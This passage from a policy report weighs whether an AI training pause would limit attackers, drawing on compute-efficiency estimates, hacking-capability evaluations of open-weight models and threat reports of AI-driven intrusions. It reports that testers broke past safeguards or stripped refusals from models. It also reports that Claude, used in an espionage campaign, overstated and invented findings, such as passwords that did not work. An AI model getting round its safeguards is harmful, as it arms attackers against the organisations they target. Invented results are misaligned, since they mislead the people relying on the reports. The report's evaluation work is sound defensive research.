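A follower with 10,000 chips could start such a run after about two years at the slowest rate, or after seven months at the fastest. The 28-chip figure assumes that an exceptionally fast rate continues for two years, so it is not a realistic forecast. Even at the slowest rate, though, many more developers could do a frontier-level run during a long pause.

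The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. A follower that distils a stronger model can reach that model's level with much less computation than the original developer used. An estimate that includes these savings will be higher than one that counts only better training methods. The difference matters for a pause because distillation requires an existing stronger model. Distillation would help followers reach the old frontier with less computation but would not help them much beyond it.

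A pause might also slow improvements in training methods. Some methods can be shown to work only in large runs, which a broad pause would forbid, and the leading companies have most of the chips for testing them. Followers would also have fewer new American methods to adopt. However, researchers could continue smaller experiments, and under a cap on computing power, any company that found a way to do more with the same amount would benefit. The paused companies might move researchers from building larger models to making training more efficient.

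On these estimates, the weakness that Rodriguez sees in computing limits could soon matter. A fixed limit that allowed runs of up to 10,000 chips for five months would rule out today's frontier models at first, but at the slowest estimate it would permit equally capable ones after about two years. To keep followers below the same level of capability, regulators would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds every year, and by more if the higher estimates are right.

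## Attackers' access with and without a pause: a worked comparison

A pause may limit what attackers gain, but it may also slow defenders. The comparison below, which is original to this report, uses simple arithmetic and round numbers to illustrate how large one effect must be to outweigh the other. Its results are not forecasts.

### Measuring exposure in months

The comparison measures capability in months of frontier progress, where one month is the average monthly gain of the best models at the recent pace. Today's frontier is at 0. Open-weight models start at −6, meaning they match the best closed models of six months ago. That lag is within the range AISI measured for hacking. Deployed defences start at −12, which is a guess. At that level, a typical organisation can withstand attacks made with the frontier models of a year ago but nothing stronger.

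Exposure is the level of open-weight models minus the level of deployed defences, so today it is 6. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of when to release open weights, also counts protection only once defenders have deployed it.

The table gives the position after 12 months. Without a pause, open-weight models stay six months behind a moving frontier.

| Arrangement | What happens to open-weight models | Their level after 12 months | Attacker progress prevented |
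|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | They advance at full speed | +6 | None |
| Only the leaders pause | They advance at full speed and pass the old frontier after six months | +6 | None |
| Cap at today's frontier | They reach the cap after six months and stop | 0 | 6 months |
| All large training and release stop | Post-training improves existing ones by a quarter-month each month | −3 | 9 months |

### The break-even condition

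A pause raises exposure if it prevents more defensive progress than attacker progress. After a year, exposure is A − D without a pause and A′ − D′ with one, where A and A′ are the open-weight levels and D and D′ are the defence levels. The second is larger only when D − D′ is larger than A − A′. The starting level of defences cancels out in D − D′, so the guess of −12 doesn't affect whether a pause helps.

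Hardening speed is the number of months of frontier progress that defences gain in each calendar month. Dividing the last column of the table by 12 gives the loss of hardening speed at which a pause makes no difference. That loss is 0.75 if all large training and release stop, and 0.5 under the cap. If only the leaders pause and followers don't slow down, it is 0, so any loss of hardening speed leaves defenders worse off.

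The cap prevents no attacker progress in the first six months of a pause, because followers are still below it. After that, each month of the pause prevents a month of attacker progress. The break-even loss therefore rises from 0.5 for a one-year pause to 0.75 for two years and 0.83 for three. A six-month cap would leave defenders worse off if it slowed them at all, unless it led to a longer one.

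### A case for each side

Suppose that defenders under the cap harden at 0.5 months per month using existing models. After a year, defences have risen from −12 to −6 and open-weight models have reached 0. Exposure is 6, the same as at the start, after peaking at 9 halfway through the year.

A supporter of the pause might expect defenders to go no faster without one, because they lack people to install fixes. In that case, defences would still be at −6 after a year but open-weight models would be at +6, so exposure would be 12, twice the figure under the cap. After a second year, exposure would have fallen to 0 under the cap and risen to 18 without it.

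An opponent of a pause might expect newer models to raise the hardening speed to 1.5. Without a pause, defences would then rise from −12 to +6 and exposure would be 0. The cap would have prevented 6 months of attacker progress but also 12 months of hardening.

The next table shows exposure after 12 months at three hardening speeds. Readers can compare two arrangements using a different speed for each. A negative number means defences can withstand more than open-weight models can do.

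| Arrangement | Hardening at 0.5 | Hardening at 1.0 | Hardening at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the leaders pause | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Cap at today's frontier | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| All large training and release stop | 3 | −3 | −9 |

If defenders can manage 0.5 with existing models, newer models would have to more than double that speed for the cap to raise exposure. That would be hard to do if, as Lawfare suggests, frontier models have so far sped up finding flaws much more than developing patches.

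Under the cap, the adaptation buffer that Toner describes shrinks from six months to zero. Exposure can still fall, because no stronger model is coming that defenders would need warning about.

For people who are unsure which case is right, the choice also depends on how harm grows with exposure. Commey allows a large gap between attackers and defenders to do disproportionately more harm than a small one. Suppose that harm equals the square of exposure, and that without a pause the hardening speed is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Average exposure without a pause is then 6, the same as under the cap with hardening at 0.5, but average harm is 72 (the average of 144 and 0), compared with 36 under the cap. Someone would have to be more than 75 per cent confident in the faster speed to prefer no pause.

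That result would reverse if harm levelled off as models got stronger. For example, if attackers could already break into most hospitals, a stronger model might add little to the damage there.

### If followers slow down when the leaders stop

The least realistic assumption in the first table is that followers keep full speed after the leaders halt. If followers slow to half speed, open-weight models reach 0 after a year instead of +6, and the break-even loss rises from 0 to 0.5. In general, the break-even loss for a halt by the leaders equals the fraction of speed that followers lose.

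Half speed is close to one published estimate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have less to copy.

An economist's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how that slowdown could work. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Each month, learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it adds less as the follower gets closer. In a simple version with constant research speeds, suppose a follower stays six months behind a leader that is still advancing, but needs 12 months to catch up once the leader halts. Learning must then supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress when the halt begins.

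The follower's own research would therefore add only about 0.2 months of progress each month. Open-weight models would climb from −6 to about −2 in the first six months and reach the old frontier, at 0, six months later. After that they would advance by about 0.2 a month, reaching roughly +2 two years into the pause, compared with +18 without a pause. In that case, a long halt by the leaders alone would be nearly as restrictive as a cap.

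That conclusion depends on the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The calculation shows how both figures could be true but does not confirm them. The conclusion also depends on followers having far fewer chips than the leaders. In Gan's fuller version of the calculation, in which computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research, a follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months.

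### Other lags and faster post-training

A shorter lag makes the cap more useful in its first year, because followers reach the cap sooner. With a four-month lag, the cap prevents eight months of attacker progress over the year, and the break-even loss is 0.67. With a seven-month lag, it prevents five months of progress, and the break-even loss is 0.42. The shorter lag is still worse for defenders today, because exposure is 8 instead of 5.

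Anthropic has argued that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If open-weight models trailed by 12 months, a one-year cap would prevent nothing, because they would reach the cap only as it ended. If all large training and release stopped instead, the lag would not change the result, because open-weight models would gain only what post-training adds, whatever their starting capability.

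Post-training may add more than the quarter-month of progress per month assumed here. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scores 142.2 on Epoch AI's general index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released about six months later, scores 146.5, although Epoch AI estimates that both took almost the same computing power to train. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so this 4.3-point gain equals 3.7 months of frontier progress, or about 0.6 months of progress per month. If post-training continued at that rate, open-weight models would reach today's frontier after ten months, even though all large training had stopped. The break-even loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.4.

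This check probably overstates what would happen in a pause. DeepSeek could learn from newer closed models during those months, and some of the gain may have come from changes other than post-training. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores also overlap. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a more careful method, which measures an improvement by how much extra training computation would have produced it. Repeating that measurement on one open-weight model every few months would give a better estimate than the quarter-month figure.

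### What the comparison leaves out

**State attackers.** A state that can steal closed models is already at 0, so its exposure figure is 12. A cap would stop its gains at once, and the break-even loss over a year would be one month per month. A state that secretly trained its own models would lose nothing under a cap. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that every actor starts with some of the capabilities an attack requires, so the same exposure can mean different uplift for different attackers.

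**Differences among defenders.** A bank whose defences stand at −3 has an exposure of −3 today, and a hospital at −18 has an exposure of 12. If newer models helped only the bank, average hardening speed would rise while the hospital fell further behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the related point that even if more investment eventually favours defenders, it helps only the organisations that invest.

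**Changes in hardening speed.** Defenders may slow down as flaws pile up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue and allows for AI speeding up attacks, flaw discovery and patching. For some combinations of offensive and defensive AI, the queue becomes unstable. A defender in that position could get a better model every few months and still see its backlog of unpatched flaws grow.

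Exposure measures how capable the available models are, but not how many people use them or how many developers can build them. The number of such developers rises as training becomes more efficient, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Attacks could therefore increase under a cap even while exposure fell.

Progress sometimes comes in jumps, so how much a cap prevents depends on its timing. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview's jump at about seven months of progress. If a jump that large came just before a cap, followers would start 13 months below the ceiling, and the cap would prevent nothing in its first year. If the cap came just before the jump, it would prevent much more than the table shows. A jump in open-weight models would be harder on defenders. At a hardening speed of 0.5, they would need 14 months to make up for a seven-month jump,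 even if open-weight models did not improve further.

Subtracting defence from attack assumes that a month of one equals a month of the other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that one model might be better at finding flaws while another is better at patching them or detecting intruders, and that these abilities need not share a scale. This weakens the exact break-even figures more than the condition behind them.

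Biology needs separate figures. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other capabilities, so the six-month lag may not apply. Hardening is also slower in biology. If newer models could do little to improve biological defences within a year, a pause would set defenders back little in that time, and preventing even a small amount of attacker progress would lower exposure. Over a decade, a pause could instead raise exposure if stronger models would have greatly sped up vaccine development.

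### When the pause ends

Developers may progress faster after a pause than before it, because they can keep adding chips while paused. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for a period in which AI does much of the research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. By Gan's formula, if developers pause for the first 12 months of that period, a capability that would have arrived at month 12 arrives 7 months late, and one that would have arrived at month 18 arrives only about 5 months late.

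Much of the delay to attackers could therefore disappear after the restart. Defenders would keep the fixes they had made, but they would have less time to respond to each new model. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave large amounts of unused computing power that developers could use for training if an agreement broke down. The hardwired pause would reduce this risk by limiting the supply of training chips.

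More chips would also make a secret restart faster. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, a follower that cheats on the first day takes 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it waits a year before cheating, it takes 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it takes 5.7. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations faster later in a pause than at the beginning.

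## What tests show about the help open-weight models give attackers

The worked comparison measured how capable open-weight models are, not how much they help attackers. Researchers can test a model on its own, test it after modifying it to be as dangerous as possible, or test whether people with access to it do better than people without it.

### What each kind of test can prove

A capability score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes by itself. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks under the test's conditions, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, because the same model might do better with a better set-up. In 2025, for example, two weeks of work on the software around a leading model raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

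Testers also usually leave a model's refusal training in place. In a worst-case test, they train the model further to make it as capable as possible at hacking or biology and remove its tendency to refuse, as a determined attacker might, before scoring it. This better indicates what attackers could do with an open-weight model, but they may later find better methods than the testers used.

Neither kind of test measures uplift directly. A model might score well on tasks that attackers already find easy, or give correct advice that a beginner can't carry out. An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. Without random assignment, existing differences between the two groups can look like effects of the model. For example, UK AISI reports that novices who consulted a model more during laboratory experiments were more likely to succeed,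 but the most motivated novices may have asked more questions and been more likely to succeed anyway.

Uplift trials are slow and expensive. Newer models are often out by the time the results are published, and the volunteers in the trials may be less persistent than real attackers. Most published evidence on hacking therefore consists of capability scores.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to become public. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build an attack from each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's web-page software. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches on the way to a complete attack, averaged over all the flaws.

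Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test of 41 flaws, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The score includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 didn't achieve full control of the target on any of the flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. A beginner who could not finish the attack would have gained almost nothing from Kimi K3's partial progress, though an expert might have saved some time.

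Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

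Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The testers switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can only use those models with the filters on. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a filtered American model might therefore find a much smaller difference than the gap between 32 and 76. The institutes call their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run.

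### Other tests of Chinese models

CAISI had already tested the strongest earlier open-weight model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The size of the gap depended on the test:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive, a set of hard hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 scored just over half as high as Opus 4.8 at building attacks, but about four-fifths as high on the puzzles. Whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview scored higher also depended on the test. A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for ranking models or estimating how much they would help an attacker.

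CAISI also gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which a legitimate researcher might also set. CAISI did not test a modified copy, and it treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further and built complete attacks in Anthropic's ExploitBench tests. At the same success rate, Kimi K3 would have built about five in its 41 attempts instead of none, although the testers and their set-ups were different. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

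In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple methods that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports that Anthropic also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to refuse less, and that the copy kept most of its ordinary abilities. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

Anthropic then had researchers work with the models, which comes closer to measuring uplift. They used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, in drivers and in network devices, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to turn two known flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that the attack took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, at a cost of $20.40 for the model time. The model evidently did most of the work, but no comparison group attempted the same job without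 it. The experiment also doesn't show whether a beginner would have known what to ask for or how to use the result.

In a test published in November by the Israeli security company A Security, no closed model did better than either of the open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company built web applications with planted flaws and some ordinary defences, such as firewalls. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek's model found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run, and the other closed models did worse.

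Each target had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is only about one flaw. The test left out Anthropic's models. Every model worked through the same 100 leads inside A Security's own system, so none had to plan the whole attack. Still, the system's help may be realistic, since attackers can build similar software. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85.

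These results suggest that the best closed models have a large lead at difficult exploits and long operations, but may have little or no lead at finding common flaws in websites. Many organisations are vulnerable because of common flaws, so an open-weight model could do a lot of harm without matching the best closed models.

### What people could do with a model in biology

The best direct evidence on how much AI models help people with biology is a randomised trial of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the main series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

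Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to show that the models made no difference. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and by the usual statistical standards it would have needed about 320 in each to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate.

After seeing the results, the researchers also estimated how much the models helped with a typical single task. People with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

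Small effects on single tasks can matter if an attack requires several. If an attack needed three independent steps and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the attacker would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. With the ends of the interval in place of 1.4, that figure would range from 0.4 to 18. The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for most novices, but a wide range of effects remains possible.

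The trial also provides little evidence about the models available now. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag, they had matched the general ability of the best mid-2025 models by around the end of that year. No one seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, open or closed.

Models seem to help more with written work. In a study reported by UK AISI, non-experts who used frontier models had odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 per cent of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, this would mean that about 34 per cent of the group with models had.

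The two results are compatible. A model can supply instructions in seconds, but a novice still has to handle materials correctly, notice mistakes and keep going for weeks. Better troubleshooting advice may make this work easier. By late 2025, every frontier model UK AISI tested answered written questions about failed experiments better than human experts did.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is one of the few 2026 results on an open-weight model and biology. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that the model's safeguards are weaker than those of the American models, but it is not evidence that the model would help a novice succeed.

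### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained copies of the larger model further to make them as capable as possible, some in biology and others in hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares these copies with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

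The modified copies performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these findings.

The comparison with other open-weight models is more informative about uplift than the comparison with o3. OpenAI could monitor people using o3 but not people running gpt-oss privately, so a model weaker than o3 could still give an attacker something new. The comparison with o3 is useful mainly for checking that the modified copies were below the level OpenAI considered dangerous.

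OpenAI had an interest in releasing its own model, and the results depend on how hard it tried to make the copies dangerous. Attackers have also had more than a year since then to improve their own copies. A developer can still learn more from this kind of test than from scoring an unmodified model, and it must run the test before release, while it can still decide not to publish.

### Uplift compared with what?

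Whether gpt-oss was dangerous depended partly on what attackers already had. Marginal uplift is the improvement a new model gives over the best tools an attacker could otherwise use. Those tools include earlier open-weight models, ordinary hacking software, hired help, and closed models whose safeguards the attacker can get past. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later.

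Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones show how much the choice of baseline matters. In the table, the number of steps each model completed alone is a rough proxy for what an attacker could achieve with it.

| What the attacker could otherwise use | Steps without Kimi K3 | Steps Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and no hacking skill | 0 (assumed) | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 6 |
| A leading closed model without its filters | 28.5 | None |

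Kimi K3 greatly helps an unskilled attacker who would otherwise have no AI. But anyone could already download GLM-5.2 when Kimi K3 came out, so GLM-5.2 was the right baseline for most criminals. Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 gets unskilled attackers six steps further and gives them a small chance of completing the attack. It would be of no use to a state that had stolen a leading closed model.

By that standard, some releases add little. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 in all the fields CAISI tested, including hacking. GLM-5.3 added more, because neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had been shown to build complete attacks at a similar rate.

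A regulator that judges each release only against the previous one could miss a large cumulative increase in capability. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored about 8 percentage points more than GLM-5.2, which a regulator might reasonably consider a small enough increase to allow. Seven increases of that size would take open-weight models past the 76 per cent that the leading American models averaged in July. To notice this, the regulator would also have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of a year earlier.

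Test scores can also miss part of what an open-weight model adds. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private AI agents could greatly change most criminal groups by helping with many tasks, though no single task holds these groups back. For a group that avoids closed models because their developers watch for abuse, an open-weight model could be a big improvement even if it scores lower than the closed ones.

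A pause can prevent only the extra help attackers would get from models that nobody has trained yet, so evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous doesn't show, by itself, that a pause would help. A pause would do most to protect organisations that attackers can't break into with GLM-5.3 but could with its successors.

### From test networks to real targets

AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones for reasons besides the lack of active defenders. The designers of The Last Ones made sure that there was a route through the network, and a well-run company's network might not have one. Each attempt also starts inside the network, so the test leaves out the work of getting in.

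A Security's test included some automatic defences, and the models still found most of the planted flaws. That suggests such defences don't reliably stop current open-weight models. But nobody was watching for attacks during the test, and finding a flaw in a website is only one part of most serious break-ins.

Test scores can also understate the threat of real attacks. In most of these tests the model works alone, whereas a skilled criminal could step in when it got stuck. Criminals can also try many targets. Suppose Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten fell to one in a hundred against real companies. A group that already had a way into 1,000 networks could still take over about ten of them. If each attempt cost the $46 that AISI calculated for GLM-5.2, computing would cost about $4,600 per network taken over. Failed attempts would alert some defenders, but possibly too late to help the other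 companies.

A randomised trial could measure how much open-weight models add. Researchers would build copies of typical networks, such as a hospital's and a bank's, with normal security software and staff on duty. They would recruit teams ranging from beginners to professionals and randomly give them one of three sets of tools:

- ordinary hacking software and the best open-weight model of a year earlier;
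- the same software and the newest open-weight model, in a version that the researchers had already modified to refuse less;
- the same software and the best closed model, with the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

The main result would be the share of teams in each group that reached a set goal, such as copying protected files, before the defenders stopped them. The difference between the first two groups would be the newest model's marginal uplift. The third group would show whether attackers could have done as well with a closed model. Adding a group with no AI would show the total uplift, which matters less for deciding on a new release.

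If 10 per cent of teams succeeded with the older model and 20 per cent with the newer one, the trial would need about 200 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. Researchers could reduce the cost by recruiting individuals instead of teams or by measuring how far each participant got, but partial progress can be misleading, as Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show. They would also need to finish within a few months, before another open-weight model changed the baseline.

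A similar trial in biology could use harmless materials and compare novices who have current open-weight models with novices who have the internet and older models. It would need several hundred people in each group, unless the models have become so helpful that a much smaller trial could detect the effect.

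## What threat reports show about real misuse

Until someone runs such trials, the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from threat intelligence reports, where AI developers and security companies describe attacks they have investigated. These reports can show what a group did with a model, but seldom what it would have achieved without one. They also cover only the attacks that someone detected.

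### Who can see an attacker's model

The developer of a closed model can read an attacker's requests and the model's answers on its own service, link accounts that seem to belong to the same group, and ban them. It knows little about what the group does elsewhere. Anthropic notes in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it can see only the use of its own Claude models.

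Security companies see attacks in their customers' networks, where investigators often can't tell which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Kaspersky into a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The model ran on the attackers' own server. The program on the victims' machines contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received.

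If an attacker runs a downloaded model privately, neither the developer nor security companies can see it unless the attacker makes a mistake. Such mistakes revealed several of the best-documented cases of 2026. One group left its control server intermittently exposed to the internet, and others left working files or screenshots where researchers could find them. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases.

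### Anthropic's espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It banned the group's accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

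The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that divided each operation into small tasks. People chose the targets, approved main steps such as moving from scouting to attack and using stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

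Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several a second. That is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how much of the work was useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

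Outsiders can't easily check the account, because the report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could look for. Anthropic also uses the case to argue that defenders need Claude, which it sells. But the company had a commercial reason to keep quiet about an attack its safeguards failed to prevent.

Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 because the group depended on a closed model. Open-weight models have since done as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as Claude models released after the operation. A similar group could now attempt the whole operation with an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer could ban it.

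### The DeepSeek campaign in 14 countries

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a larger campaign that relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. CrowdStrike, a security company, links the group it calls Vapor Panda to China. Over 11 days in October 2026, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

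Vapor Panda used agent software called ARTEX, which divides an intrusion among several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX can connect to models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The group ran it mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

A human operator set the goals and gave written instructions in Chinese at decision points. The AI agents chose the commands and tried another route when one failed. Against a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a file of access keys from 2022, and the agents used the keys to read officials' email. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since 2022, and could have blocked this route without AI by changing them.

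The number of successful attacks is less clear. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the group was active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been breached, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. Nine is the safer figure, though it too rests on CrowdStrike's evidence alone. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that the company cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

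The case shows that a state-linked group used a model with public weights, but the group may not have needed the weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service. If Vapor Panda used that service, DeepSeek could in principle have banned it, whereas nobody could have blocked the group from using a downloaded copy.

Price may explain the choice better than secrecy. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit for one run of AISI's simulated attack. At the prices AISI calculated, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and almost $1,200 with one of Anthropic's Opus models. These figures are rough because input and output tokens have different prices.

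Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop the campaign, because agent software is as hard to recall as published weights. Its author published it in late July as a tool for testing an organisation's own security and took it down on 8 October because of misuse, but Vapor Panda began using it nine days later. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November.

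### What happened in Taiwan

The attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 is weaker evidence about open-weight models, although opponents of a pause have relied on it. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' system had produced. The files describe a four-day operation that mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

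The system ran up to eight agents at a time, using two open-source programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Both programs can work with closed models, and Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that Dream could not determine which model powered them. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* refers to eight AI models, apparently a mistake for the eight agents.

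The Taiwan case therefore doesn't prove the Washington Free Beacon's claim that hackers already use automated systems built on open-weight models. The Vapor Panda campaign, two months after the Free Beacon's essay, comes much closer to proving it.

Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream's head of strategy called the attack autonomous from end to end, while its report calls it almost autonomous, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*. Taiwan's digital ministry described a "hybrid approach" in which hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).

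The ministry and Dream may not have been describing the same events. Dream did not name the victim, and the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan through a person who knew about the incident. Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) then reported that Taiwan had confirmed detecting AI-assisted attacks in July. But according to *Агенцията за ядрена безопасност на Тайван е ударена от безпрецедентна атака с ИИ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, the ministry said its attack began on 20 July, while Dream dates both the operation and its own discovery of the archive to the start of the month. One of the dates may be wrong, or there may have been two attacks.

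### State groups, criminals and a possible beginner

Other reports from 2026 suggest these were not isolated cases. Microsoft found another group, which it calls Storm-0940, using ARTEX. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attackers as state-sponsored and reports that they targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some, in several cases in less than three hours.

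Since late August, Google's threat researchers have found several criminal groups, including extortion gangs, using ARTEX in break-ins that Google was called to investigate. ARTEX works with both open and closed models, so its spread among criminals doesn't show which kind they prefer.

Trend Micro, a security company, used leaked conversations to trace a campaign against six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped the attackers at every stage, from breaking in to moving through the networks, and they sometimes stole the data they wanted. The details matched two other published accounts of the group's activity, so this case is better corroborated than most.

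The closest thing to evidence that AI has made a beginner more capable comes from South Korea. CrowdStrike attributes an ARTEX campaign against financial companies there to an individual in China, probably working alone. *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (Fu 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that the attack on one bank affected an estimated 67,000 people and that the attacker was probably 26 years old. The attacker asked an AI model where to sell the stolen data.

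Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks to the public, told Fu that this question showed the attacker was a complete novice who could not have carried out such an attack five years earlier. But someone can know how to break into a bank without knowing the market for stolen data. To show that ARTEX made the attacker more capable, investigators would need evidence of what the attacker could do before using it, such as earlier failed attempts.

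### Do attackers prefer open-weight models?

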